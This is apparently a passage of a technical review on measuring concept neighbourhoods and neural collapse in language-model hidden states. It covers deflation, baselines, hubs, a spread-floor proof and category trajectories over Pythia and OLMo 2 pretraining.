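
Except for two raw layers in Gemma, no layer passed until the study had removed four directions. The search is a useful second check because it doesn't rely on the strict ordering rule, and chance would give only 2.5%.

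The value k = 4 may be related to the number of languages. The centres of five languages span at most four dimensions, so removing four directions could remove most of the differences between languages. If so, there is no particular reason to use k = 4 for words from a single language. The direction of largest variance among those words might be the difference between animals and tools, and deflation would then erase the distinction the researcher wants to measure. Results at several values of k, including zero, would show whether this has happened.

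Mahalanobis distance is a reasonable alternative to deflation. It keeps every direction but divides each by its standard deviation. In the small example, this shrinks the first coordinate from ±10 to ±1, so a change of language and a change of meaning cover the same distance. Applied to the 1,200 sentences without deflation, it gave a different order. Close translations were nearest to each other, sentences with different meanings came next, and free rewordings of one meaning were farthest apart. This is probably because rewordings differ along low-variance directions, which the division stretches. Close translations stayed nearest in all 92 variations the study tested, but the complete order held in only 41.

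So "order by meaning" is a finding about cosine after deflation. A researcher who reports it should name both.

### Does deflation remove concepts too?

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, provide indirect evidence that it mostly spares them. For each of 27 contrasts between paired words, they averaged the differences between the paired words' final-layer hidden states to get a direction. In all 17 models, these directions tended to lie along dimensions of low variance.

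A random direction also leans towards low variance, because it spreads its length evenly over all the dimensions and most of them have little variance. When Acharya and colleagues compared the concept directions with random ones, the concept directions leaned further towards low variance in 13 of the 17 models, all but two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE. This smaller count is the better one to quote because it accounts for how far a random direction would lean.

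This result also may not carry over to deflation, because it concerns variance in the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token and performs the model's last linear step. Deflation takes its directions from the hidden states, and these need not match the directions in the unembedding matrix. The study also found that, in six of eight models, a classifier could identify English parts of speech better from the top tenth of the directions than from the bottom tenth. Removing the top directions therefore requires special care in studies of how nouns and verbs group.

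### The same word over and over

Suppose a researcher collects 20 sentences for each of 100 words, keeps all 2,000 hidden states, and finds a neighbourhood purity of 1.0 with eight neighbours. Each use of "sparrow" has 19 others in the data, which can easily fill all eight places. If they do, the score would still be 1.0 even if the researcher had assigned the 100 words to categories at random.

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) measured how strong this effect is. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each ending in a noun, with one to 10,000 different nouns per set. For a set with m uses of each noun, the same-word fraction is the share of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours that are uses of the same noun. In Qwen3-8B, this fraction stayed close to 1 through the early and middle layers. In the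 final layers it fell to about 0.2–0.4 for the sets with the most different nouns, still far above what unclustered points would give.

Purity computed over separate uses of words therefore mostly measures word identity in the early and middle layers. In the last layers, it could also drop just because the uses of each word drift apart, even if the arrangement of the categories stays the same.

The number of neighbours decides how much of this gets into the score. With k neighbours, the smallest possible share of neighbours that are different words is

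max(0, 1 − (m − 1)/k)

If each word has 20 uses, each use has only 19 others of the same word. Its nearest neighbours can therefore all be uses of that word when k = 8, but at least half must be uses of other words when k = 38. On the same data, a small k could measure how spread out each word's uses are, while a large k could measure how the vocabulary is arranged.

Osman and colleagues show how unequal samples can reverse a comparison. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of nouns and prepositions, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby points vary. Nouns came out higher at nearly every layer, which could be mistaken for an effect of their richer meanings. Each class had 10,000 points, but these covered more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, or about four uses of an average noun and over 200 of an average preposition. The estimate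 used 128 neighbours, so a neighbourhood covered many nouns but often only one preposition. Once both classes had 25 words of similar frequency, with 400 uses of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

The simplest remedy is to average the uses of each word into one point. A researcher who wants to keep the uses separate can instead count only neighbours that are not the same word or an inflected form of it, such as "sparrows" for "sparrow".

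### Frequency

Vectors for frequent tokens tend to lie closer to the overall mean than vectors for rare ones. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* found this in all 14 models it examined, with rank correlations between −0.25 and −0.38. If the animal names on a word list are common and the tool names are rare, a measure may separate the two groups by frequency alone.

The same study shows how to estimate how much token frequency distorts the measurement. Categories that occurred more often in the text appeared to have centres closer to the overall mean, with an average correlation of −0.61. The study then shuffled the category labels only among tokens of similar frequency, so each category kept its mix of common and rare tokens. The shuffled categories still gave a correlation of −0.44, so frequency accounted for about 70% of the apparent relationship.

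### Hubs

A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of very many others. On a flat sheet, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, but in a space with many dimensions the number can be far larger. Suppose ten animal words each lie at a distance of 1 from the origin, each along its own axis, so that any two are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. If "hammer" is at the origin, it is only 1 away from each animal and is the nearest neighbour of all ten. That single word reduces neighbourhood purity at k = 1 to 0.

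Bounias and Ploux found something similar when they linked every pair of word groups whose CamemBERT vectors passed a similarity cut-off. A few groups had up to 100 links, while many had fewer than four. In a comparable network built from how often words occur together, the maximum was 25. This evidence comes from only one model and one corpus, and the number of links depends on the similarity cut-off. But frequent tokens tend to be near the overall mean, which is a reason to look for hubs among common words in other models.

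Hubs are easy to find by counting how many other words' neighbour lists each word appears in. The average count is always k, so a word that appears in 100 lists when k = 8 is a hub. Recomputing purity without the worst hubs shows whether the result depends on them.

### Template, layer, readout and missing words

*Meaning Contracts* has several examples of choices that change a result, including which layer to measure. After deflation, the search across languages in Gemma succeeded 33% of the time at the middle layer and 70% of the time about a third of the way through the model. The study had chosen the middle layer in advance, so the 33% probably understates what Gemma can do, but picking the best of 43 layers on the same sentences would have overstated it.

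The choice of readout matters as much. In Pythia, after deflation, 21% of layers showed the order by meaning when the readout was the mean over tokens, and none did when it was the last token.

Templates can produce a result on their own, but removing some of them can also change the result by changing the number of points in each cloud. In a separate test of phrases that become more specific, *Meaning Contracts* used four families of templates, one of which contained all the sentences with cues such as "More narrowly". When the study removed these sentences and some malformed ones, the share of layers that showed the expected contraction dropped from 98% to 66%. This drop did not prove that the cues had produced the effect, because the removal had also left some clouds with fewer points than others, and log-volume has fewer terms to add when a cloud has fewer points. Once the study cut every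 cloud to 12 points, the share was 97%. The number of points is therefore worth checking before looking for a deeper explanation.

Results can also be misleading when some tokens have no measured value. An earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* described a detector that recognised unfamiliar kinds of text by their distance from category centres. It scored 0.91–0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the study had distances for only about 500 frequent tokens and gave every other token the same default value. The detector scored well because unfamiliar texts contained more of these other tokens. When the study scored only the tokens with measured distances, the detector dropped to 0.36–0.45, which is worse than guessing.

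### A cosine that centring fixes in advance

In neural collapse, the centres of the classes spread out as evenly as possible, and any two of K centres have a cosine of −1/(K − 1). Researchers have therefore taken an average cosine near this value as a sign of collapse. It isn't one. Let v₁, …, v_K be category centres after centring, so that they add up to zero, and suppose they all have length r. Then

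0 = ‖Σₖ vₖ‖² = Σₖ ‖vₖ‖² + Σ_{j≠k} vⱼ·vₖ = Kr² + K(K − 1) r² × (mean cosine)

mean cosine = −Kr² / (K(K − 1) r²) = −1/(K − 1)

The proof does not depend on what the model learned. For example, four centres on a circle at 0°, 10°, 180° and 190° form two tight pairs on opposite sides. Their six pairwise cosines are 0.985 twice, −0.985 twice and −1 twice, so the mean is −1/3, the same as for four evenly spaced centres.

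With unequal lengths the result holds only approximately, but closely enough to make the mean cosine misleading. The earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* reported a mean cosine of about −0.10 for ten categories, close to the ideal −0.111, as evidence of collapse, but random groupings of the same tokens did as well or better. The spread of the cosines is a better measure, since an even arrangement has the same cosine for every pair.

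### What random data would score

State 1 of the earlier example, with animals at 0, 2 and 4 and tools at 5, 7 and 9, is small enough to work out a null baseline by hand. There are ten ways to divide the six words into two groups of three, and their average neighbourhood purity at k = 1 is 0.40. The real division scores higher, at 0.67, but so do two of the other nine, with the same score. A random division would therefore do as well three times in ten, so the score is no evidence that the categories matter.

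For categories of equal size, the average over all shufflings is the chance that another word, chosen at random, has the same label. With eight categories of 20 words each, this is 19/159, or about 0.12.

Shuffled labels are a fair comparison when a person compiled the categories without looking at the hidden states, but they are much too easy to beat when k-means made the groups from the same points. For example, points spread evenly along a line form no groups. Cutting the line into ten equal pieces still reduces the variance inside each piece to a hundredth of the total, while groups chosen at random have nearly the full variance.

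*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* had this problem with real models. For vocabularies of 24,000 to 26,000 tokens, its k-means groups had a CDNV 703 to 865 times better than shuffled groups. The study then generated random points with the same covariance as the real ones, so they had the same spread in every direction but no clumps. K-means groups of these random points still beat shuffled groups by a factor of 458 to 769. Across all the comparisons, including some with only about 500 frequent tokens, the improvement over shuffled groups was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large for the real data as for the random points.

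This test may be too strict. If real categories are far apart, they increase the variance along the line between them, and the random points have the same variance. Learned structure could therefore contribute more than a factor of 1.75, but the data don't support a factor in the hundreds.

An untrained copy of the model is a different kind of baseline, since even its hidden states have some order. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, untrained models had about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones.

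Comparisons over the course of training also require checking that the checkpoint files are different. The study's earlier software requested eight checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B but loaded the final model eight times, without an error message. The resulting curve was perfectly flat, which revealed the mistake but could have been mistaken for evidence that training doesn't change the categories. In the study's later work on OLMo 2, fingerprints of the weights confirmed that all 14 checkpoints were distinct.

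### Two-dimensional maps

Papers often show concept neighbourhoods as coloured dots on a flat map. Principal component analysis (PCA) draws the map along the two directions of largest variance, which are the first that deflation would remove. A PCA map of the 1,200 sentences would probably separate them by language. Another common method, UMAP, links each point to its neighbours and looks for a flat layout that keeps the links short. According to ICLR Blogposts, the result depends on settings such as the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between dots. Clusters on a UMAP map may look tight because of the minimum distance chosen.

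Two scores measure how far a map preserves neighbourhoods. Trustworthiness falls when points that are neighbours on the map were not neighbours in the original space. Continuity falls when original neighbours end up apart on the map. For N points and k neighbours, with k below N/2,

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σ_{j∈Uₖ(i)} (r(i, j) − k)

Here Uₖ(i) is the set of i's false neighbours, the points that are among its k nearest on the map but not in the original space, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among i's original neighbours, where the nearest has rank 1. The penalty is larger for a false neighbour that was further down the original ranking. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the original space swapped.

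Suppose "sparrow", "wren", "trout" and "hammer" start at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and a map moves only "hammer", to 0.4. With k = 1, the factor in front of the sum is 2/16 = 1/8.

- On the map, "hammer" is the nearest neighbour of both birds, and "sparrow" is the nearest neighbour of "hammer". All three of these neighbours were originally ranked third, so each costs 2. Trustworthiness is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25.
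- The two birds were originally each other's nearest neighbours and are now ranked second, which costs 1 each. "Trout" was nearest to "hammer" and is now third, which costs 2. Continuity is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

Neither score uses category labels. A map can have a trustworthiness of 1 and still show animals and tools completely mixed, if they are mixed in the original space. Some papers use "trustworthiness" for neighbourhood purity, which does depend on labels. Readers can tell which measure was used from the formula.

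### When similar neighbours look like a concept

People are good at finding a theme in any set of similar sentences. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, where they tried to work out what single entries of BERT's sentence vectors represent. They looked up the sentences with the highest values for entry 221 in the last layer. Taken alone, each source of sentences seemed to show what the entry represents: the questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, the sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and the sentences from novels had someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case.

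The team then had annotators look for themes in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how it had chosen each set. Both annotators found a theme in 80% of the sets from single entries and 82% of the sets from random directions, which nobody would expect to stand for a concept. They both found one in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this largely by local similarity. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same part of the space, where sentences tend to resemble each other. The four text collections also occupy different parts of the space, so the same direction has a different theme in each. To test this explanation, they compared the distances among the top sentences with the distances to those sentences' nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a theme than for those without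 (0.026 against 0.010). Both figures are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so local similarity may not explain everything. Annotators also differed widely in how readily they saw themes.

Some directions were real. The frequency of some words rose or fell steadily along an entry in all four collections, more often than expected by chance.

Listing the ten nearest neighbours of "sparrow" and then naming what they have in common is not enough to show that they form a concept, because neighbours nearly always have something in common. Testing for a concept requires choosing the category before looking at the neighbours, then trying it on words and texts that played no part in the choice.

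### A short protocol

1. **Held-out words.** Choose the layer, readout, number of neighbours and amount of deflation on one set of words, and report the score on another. A second source of text is better still.
2. **Several templates.** Put the same words into several sentence frames, with equal numbers of points, and give the score for each frame as well as the average.
3. **An untrained model.** Run the same words through the same architecture with random weights. When comparing checkpoints, confirm that their weights differ.
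4. **Shuffled labels.** Shuffle them many times among words of similar frequency. All the uses of one word must keep the same label, because shuffling the uses separately would hide the effect of word identity and make the baseline too low.
5. **Matched random points.** Whenever an algorithm chose the groups from the hidden states, run it on random points with the same covariance. For a concept direction, use random directions, as Acharya and colleagues did.
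6. **Intervals over words.** Fifty sentences with "sparrow" are fifty measurements of one word, so the uncertainty depends on the number of words. Resample the words' finished scores, because resampling the words themselves would put some in twice, and each copy would become the other's nearest neighbour. For a claim about models in general, count models. Acharya and colleagues treat each of their 17 models as one observation, since the 27 contrasts within a model share the same set of directions.

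## Why do categories not shrink to single points?

If an image classifier trains for long enough, each of its categories can shrink almost to a point. Its hidden states for all the training photos of cats become nearly the same vector, and those for dogs converge on a different one. In language models, however, the hidden states just before "sparrow" in different sentences stay widely scattered even after training ends. This may be because training stops before the collapse is complete, or because the scatter contains information the model needs for its predictions.

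### Collapse in image classifiers

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described this pattern and named it neural collapse. They trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets, with equally many training images in every class, and continued after the networks got practically every training image right. The weights keep changing after that point because training minimises a loss, not the number of errors. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 makes no error but still has a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, which falls to 0.01 if the probability rises to 0.99. During this last phase, the networks approached a state with four properties:

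1. The final hidden states of each class converge on the centre of that class.
2. The class centres end up equally far from the overall mean and at equal angles to each other, as far apart as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
3. The output layer has one weight vector per class, and this vector comes to point the same way as the class centre.
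4. The network in effect picks the class with the nearest centre.

Papyan and colleagues prove that an optimal linear output layer has the last two properties whenever the first two hold. They also associate collapse with better performance on new images. In 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when the training errors vanished. But the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, two of the three networks got worse, one of them falling from 65.0% to 62.4%.

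Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the collapse often occurs on the training images but not on new ones. In some of their experiments, more collapse made the last layer's features less useful for other tasks. They also point out that a network which sees each example at most once can't collapse on its training data, yet can perform as well as one that collapses. Developers often train language models on less than one full pass through the data, so a lack of collapse in these models doesn't mean that something went wrong.

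### The conditions that language breaks

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for the same four properties in language models. They treated next-token prediction as classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. The class "sparrow" then consists of the hidden states from which the model has to predict "sparrow" as the next word. BIRD is a group of these classes rather than a class itself.

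Neural collapse normally requires four conditions, and language meets none of them:

- **Few classes.** Placing K centres at equal angles takes K − 1 dimensions. Wu and Papyan's corpus has 29,233 different tokens, and their widest model has 1,024 dimensions.
- **Equal frequencies.** The average token occurs about 16,000 times in their corpus, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
- **One right answer per input.** The same text can continue with different words.
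- **Training past zero error.** Most language models make only a few passes over their data and never get close to this.

The first two conditions affect how the class centres are arranged, but they don't stop each class from shrinking. Even in a plane, any number of classes could each shrink to its own point on a circle. The last condition only affects how far the process gets.

The third rules out full collapse. Over half of the sequences in the corpus begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three-quarters of these cases. If nothing precedes the phrase, the model computes the same hidden state every time. That vector belongs to the comma's class and to the classes of the other tokens that follow the phrase, so these classes can't shrink to separate points.

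The hidden states that precede different occurrences of the same word can't always be identical either. The output layer computes its probabilities from the final hidden state alone, so two contexts with the same final vector get the same probabilities for every next word. "Sparrow" can follow both "She drew a" and "The bird on the gutter was a house", but it should be far more probable after the second, so a model that predicts both correctly needs a different final vector for each.

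### How far does collapse go with scale?

Wu and Papyan trained models on TinyStories, a set of about two million short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters, with widths from 64 to 1,024 and from 1 to 12 layers. They trained for one, three or ten passes over the data and tried two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

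Larger and longer-trained models generally came closer to collapse and predicted new stories better. Size and training could produce these two effects separately, so this alone doesn't link collapse to generalisation. Wu and Papyan therefore trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. The last column of the table gives R², the share of variation in these copies' loss on new stories that each property accounts for.

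| Property | With more size and training | R² among the 21 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Small spread within classes | Improves, more with width than with depth | 0.19 |
| Centres equally far from the mean | Improves somewhat | 0.03 |
| Centres at equal angles | Angles vary more in larger models | 0.22 |
| Centres evenly spread over a sphere | Improves steadily | 0.49 |
| Output vectors aligned with centres | No clear trend with size | 0.32 |
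| Output agrees with the nearest centre | Mostly improves | 0.49 |

The third row uses the variation in the angles because centring largely fixes their average in advance. An even spread over a sphere is a looser version of equal angles, and it remains possible when there are more classes than dimensions.

There is only weak evidence that models generalise better when they have less spread within classes, the property that matters most for tightness. Wu and Papyan tested seven measures on the same 21 models, and the p-value for spread within classes was 0.049. A standard correction for seven tests would require a p-value below about 0.007. Three of the other measures meet that threshold: the even spread of the centres, their alignment with the output vectors, and agreement with the nearest centre. So there is some evidence that models with better-arranged centres generalise better.

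Some of the apparent fall in spread with scale may also come from the vectors getting longer. Wu and Papyan use the variant of CDNV that divides by the fourth power of the gap. This variant falls whenever all the vectors get longer, and in their models the class centres did move farther from the overall mean with width and training. Computing the standard CDNV for the same models would show how much of the fall comes from this growth.

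### Where the remaining spread is

Wu and Papyan's framework treats the remaining spread as unfinished collapse. Bruno Abrahao argues in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that most of it is stored information about the context. Abrahao first applies the three-way variance split to 14 finished models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. The hidden states come from the next-to-last layer, just before each token, and the categories are ten k-means groups.

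| Model | Context within a token | Token identity within a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69% | 4% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80% | 11% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85% | 8% | 7% |

In 13 of the 14 models, context accounts for 79–91% of the variance in hidden states, token identity for 4–13%, and differences between categories for 4–12%. The hidden states before bird words therefore differ mostly because the same word appears in different contexts. The exception is GPT-2 XL, whose category centres lie almost on a single line.

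The shares show no consistent trend with model size. The between-category share tends to fall with size in Pythia and Qwen and to rise in GPT-2, where the outlier is also the largest model. The proportions stay similar when the analysis covers about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500. If a lack of capacity prevented collapse, the context share should be smaller in larger models. A lack of training is harder to rule out, because none of these models came near zero error and the shares change considerably during pretraining.

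Abrahao also divides the loss into a part for choosing the category and a part for choosing the word within it. With only ten categories, the second part accounts for 59–64% of the loss in the four models tested, so most of the difficulty in prediction is in choosing between words in the same category.

### A floor for two words

For a category of just two words, Abrahao proves that the hidden states must spread out by a certain minimum if the choice between the words depends on context. Suppose the words are "sparrow" and "wren", and consider only the contexts where one of them comes next. The proof uses these quantities:

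- h is the final hidden state, and D = E‖h − E[h]‖² is its spread, where E is the average over contexts.
- u is the output layer's weight vector for "sparrow" minus the one for "wren", and its length is at most R.
- q(h) is the probability of "sparrow", given that the next word is one of the two. The output layer makes it σ(u·h), up to a constant inside the brackets, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Its average over contexts is q̄.
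- I is the information that context provides about which of the two words comes next, according to the model:

I = E[ q ln(q/q̄) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q̄)) ]

If "sparrow" is nine times as probable as "wren" in every context, I is 0. The output weights can produce this fixed preference without any spread in the hidden states. I is positive only if the preference changes with the context.

**Step 1: information requires the probabilities to vary.** Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the expression inside the average is at most

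q²/q̄ + (1 − q)²/(1 − q̄) − 1 = (q − q̄)² / (q̄(1 − q̄))

Averaging both sides gives I ≤ Var(q) / (q̄(1 − q̄)), or

Var(q) ≥ q̄(1 − q̄) I

**Step 2: varying probabilities require varying scores.** The curve σ is never steeper than 1/4. If the scores u·h of two contexts differ by some amount, their probabilities differ by at most a quarter of it. Squaring and averaging over pairs of contexts gives

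Var(u·h) ≥ 16 Var(q)

**Step 3: varying scores require spread-out hidden states.** The score depends only on the position of h along u. The variance along one direction can't exceed the total spread, so

R²D ≥ Var(u·h)

Putting the three steps together gives R²D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I, or

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

For example, if the words are equally common overall (q̄ = 0.5), R = 2 and I = 0.3 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), then

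D ≥ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.3

An I of 0.3 would arise if "sparrow" had a probability of about 0.87 in half of the contexts and 0.13 in the other half. The scores u·h would then be about +1.87 and −1.87. With a u of length 2, the hidden states would lie at least 0.93 from their mean, which makes D at least 0.87. The floor of 0.3 is correct but loose, because each step in its derivation lowers the bound.

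The proof covers only two words. Abrahao conjectures a similar floor for larger categories, but expects it to be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for a category of about 500 words. A floor that weak would show that some spread is necessary, but would not give a useful estimate of how much.

The floor also applies only to hidden states that feed directly into a linear output layer. It doesn't cover the vector for "sparrow" in a middle layer, where many studies of concepts take their measurements. The proof rules out complete collapse to a point, but because D is an absolute distance, a category could keep the spread it needs and still tighten relative to other categories if their centres moved far enough away. Longer output vectors also lower the floor, and doubling R cuts it to a quarter.

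### Testing the idea across categories

If the argument extends beyond two words, categories in which context matters more for choosing the word should be more spread out. Abrahao tested this on GPT-2, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using k-means categories (10, 20 or 50 of them) and parts of speech. For each category, the information from context is

Î = H(average probabilities) − average of H(probabilities in each context)

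where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is the I of the two-word case for any number of words. The test compares Î with the token-identity part of the spread, which is how far apart the mean vectors of the category's words are.

The two rose together in all 16 combinations of model and grouping. The rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.85 wherever there were more than ten categories. Pooled over 157 categories, the correlation was 0.755 after controlling for the number of words in a category, how often they occur, and how uncertain the choice would be without context. The last control matters because a category with many likely members might be spread out for that reason alone. However, uncertainty without context was a much weaker predictor than Î, with correlations of 0.27–0.36 for 50 categories, against 0.62–0.85 for Î.

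Since Î and the spread both come from the same model, the result could be circular. Several checks make this unlikely:

- Estimating the information from word counts in the corpus, instead of the model's probabilities, still gave a correlation of 0.68.
- With parts of speech as categories, one model's Î predicted another model's spread in all 12 ordered pairs of models, with a median correlation of 0.76.
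- Categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings that people compiled, gave correlations of 0.64–0.83.
- Shuffling the information values among the categories of each model 20,000 times never gave a pooled correlation as high as the real one.

The result also held on a second corpus. It held at the final layer in three of the four models but not in GPT-2, where a few extreme dimensions dominate.

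In a more direct test, Abrahao compared the variance of u·h with its floor, 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I, for 286 pairs of words. The variance was above the floor for every pair, but a theorem guarantees this, so only a mistake in the calculation could have given a different result. The variance was typically 21 times the floor, so the requirement explains only a small part of it.

The test's main weakness is that it doesn't explain the largest part of the spread. The floor applies to the total spread, but neither the total nor the context part tracked Î. Only the token-identity part did, and it makes up just 4–13% of the variance. Abrahao suggests that the context part also stores information about all the other words that could come next, which is plausible, but the test doesn't measure this. The evidence is also limited to English and to four base models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

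### What would settle it?

The correlation with Î doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Wu and Papyan treat every token as a class, so collapse would also move the mean vectors for "sparrow" and "wren" further apart.

Unfinished collapse fits the finding that spread fell in wider models, with more training and with stronger weight decay, as far as that fall is real. It doesn't explain why context accounts for a similar share of the variance in models of 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Storage explains this more naturally, because the text determines how much context matters, whatever the model's size. But nobody has shown how much of that 79–91% share is needed for the predictions.

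Each explanation could account for part of the spread. The final hidden states of two contexts could merge without any loss of accuracy if the contexts have the same true probabilities for every next word, but otherwise they have to stay apart.

An artificial language could distinguish between the two explanations, because its designer would know the true probabilities in every context. The designer would keep the word frequencies fixed, vary how strongly context determines the choice between "sparrow" and "wren", and train models of several sizes until long after their loss had levelled off. If the spread remains because collapse is unfinished, it should keep shrinking with more training and larger models, however strongly context determines the word. If the spread is stored information, it should stop shrinking at some point, and remain larger where context matters more.

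*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that the spread within classes kept falling over training in small models trained on artificial next-token tasks. Next-token training can therefore cause collapse when the task allows it, but nobody has yet run the experiment that varies the role of context. That experiment should also measure the final layer rather than the next-to-last one, which Abrahao mainly used. When the model processes later words, its last attention step can draw on the next-to-last layer's vectors, so it can be useful for these vectors to hold information that isn't needed to predict the next word.

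## What happens to neighbourhoods over the course of pretraining?

In the few language models that researchers have followed through pretraining, categories tighten within the first half a percent of training, then loosen for a long time. In most of these models, they later tighten again a little. The loss improves throughout. Comparing two checkpoints can therefore show tightening or loosening, depending on which two a researcher picks.

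### The trajectory in Pythia

The Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps, or weight updates, each covering about 2.1 million tokens, for a total of 300 billion. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* repeated its three-way variance split at many of the saved checkpoints. The study ran k-means once, on the final checkpoint, and kept those clusters throughout, because new clusters at every checkpoint would have made it hard to tell whether the hidden states had changed or only the clusters.

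The between-category share stayed at its starting value of about 0.03 until step 16. It rose severalfold between steps 32 and 64 in every model size with checkpoints in that interval. It peaked at 0.15–0.21 between steps 64 and 512, at 1.8 to 3.3 times its final value, then fell to a low of 0.057–0.065 between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of six sizes, it later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In Pythia-160M, for example, it rose from 0.065 at step 4,000 to 0.114 at the end of training.

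When the categories' share of the variance is 0.20, the variance of the category centres is a quarter of the variance around them, and at 0.06 it is about a sixteenth. The centres' typical distance from the overall mean, relative to the spread within categories, therefore halves between the peak and the minimum. CDNV was also best (lowest) early, at 3.1–4.9 between steps 256 and 1,000, and ended at 4.8–9.0. Context took up most of the variance that the categories lost. Its share dipped to 0.66–0.68 around the peak and later passed 0.83.

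Two sizes did not recover in this way. In Pythia-1B the share fell to 0.046 by the end of training, with only a small reversal along the way, and Abrahao doesn't know why. In Pythia-6.9B it rose by a factor of just 1.12, but this model had few checkpoints and the measurement covered fewer tokens. Pythia-2.8B is missing because of the loading error described earlier.

K-means fits its groups to the hidden states of the final checkpoint, so the groups probably fit earlier checkpoints less well. The early peak is therefore, if anything, an underestimate. The late recovery is less certain, because the share could rise simply because the hidden states are becoming more like the final ones. Grouping by part of speech avoids this problem, since those groups don't depend on any checkpoint.

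### The same measurement in OLMo 2

Abrahao then turned to OLMo 2 1B, which trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as Pythia. Before extracting any checkpoint beyond the untrained model, he fixed four criteria for calling the result a replication. OLMo 2 met three of them:

- The between-category share had to be higher at about 1 billion tokens than at the start and at 21–42 billion. It was 0.201, against 0.002 and 0.090.
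- The share had to reach a minimum and then partly recover. It fell to 0.083 at 21 billion tokens, rose to 0.124 by 1.3 trillion, and stood at 0.108 at the end of the main training stage.
- The context share had to dip early and grow back. It fell from 0.988 to 0.725 and later returned to 0.803.
- CDNV had to end at least 1.3 times as high as its early minimum. It went from 3.33 to 4.05, a factor of only 1.21, so this criterion failed.

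CDNV moved in the predicted direction but failed the criterion for the size of the change. With parts of speech as categories, the share peaked at 0.128, fell to 0.050 and recovered to 0.084, so the recovery is not just an effect of clustering the final checkpoint. However, parts of speech can only show that nouns and verbs moved apart again, not that animals and tools did.

OLMo 2 has no public checkpoints before step 300, so we can't tell when its rise begins, and its real peak may be earlier or higher than 0.201. The late recovery is not a steady return to the early peak. OLMo 2 trained for longer than Pythia, and its share dropped by about an eighth between 1.3 trillion and 4 trillion tokens. It then dropped slightly further, to 0.104, during annealing, a short final stage in which developers lower the learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step).

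The loosening after the peak doesn't seem to come only from contexts spreading out. At 1 billion tokens, context and category together account for 0.926 of OLMo 2's variance, and differences between words of the same category account for the other 0.074. Averaging each word's uses removes the variance from context, and category then accounts for 0.201/0.275, or 73%, of the rest. In the 14 finished models of the previous section, the same calculation gives 46–60%, except in GPT-2 XL. This compares different models, but it suggests that words within a category also move apart relative to the gaps between categories.

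### Why categories can form so early

A model can begin to group words before it has learned to use context well. At the start, it gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V. With plain gradient descent, the first steps change the output vector w_c of token c roughly in proportion to

Σᵢ (1[yᵢ = c] − 1/V) hᵢ = n_c μ_c − (N/V) μ_G

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at position i, yᵢ is the token that came next, and 1[yᵢ = c] is 1 if that token was c and 0 otherwise. Token c came next at n_c of the N positions, μ_c is the mean hidden state at those positions, and μ_G is the overall mean. "Sparrow" and "wren" tend to follow similar words, so their mean hidden states are similar, and their output vectors start to move in similar directions from the first step.

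The hidden states change correspondingly, each moving towards the output vectors of the tokens that follow it. *Structure Before Collapse* gives the example of "San Francisco is famous for its", which might continue with "skyscrapers", "beaches" or "restaurants". Training moves the hidden state of any other context with the same continuations in the same direction.

This account has a gap because almost every long context occurs only once in the training data, with a single next token, so most contexts have no list of continuations to share. If each context had its own next token and nothing else mattered, neural collapse theory would predict that all hidden states are equally far apart.

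### Artificial languages in which the structure disappears

*Structure Before Collapse* tested this case with three artificial languages in which every input has exactly one correct next token. In the simplest language, each input consists of an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. For example, "768, dark red, small circle" has the answer RED_CIRCLE. There are 800 inputs and eight possible answers. Nothing in the loss makes RED_CIRCLE more similar to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR.

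The study computed the inner products between all the final hidden states and correlated them with two ideal patterns. In the first, similarity is the number of attributes two inputs share, so it is 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue star. In the second, two inputs are similar only if they have the same answer.

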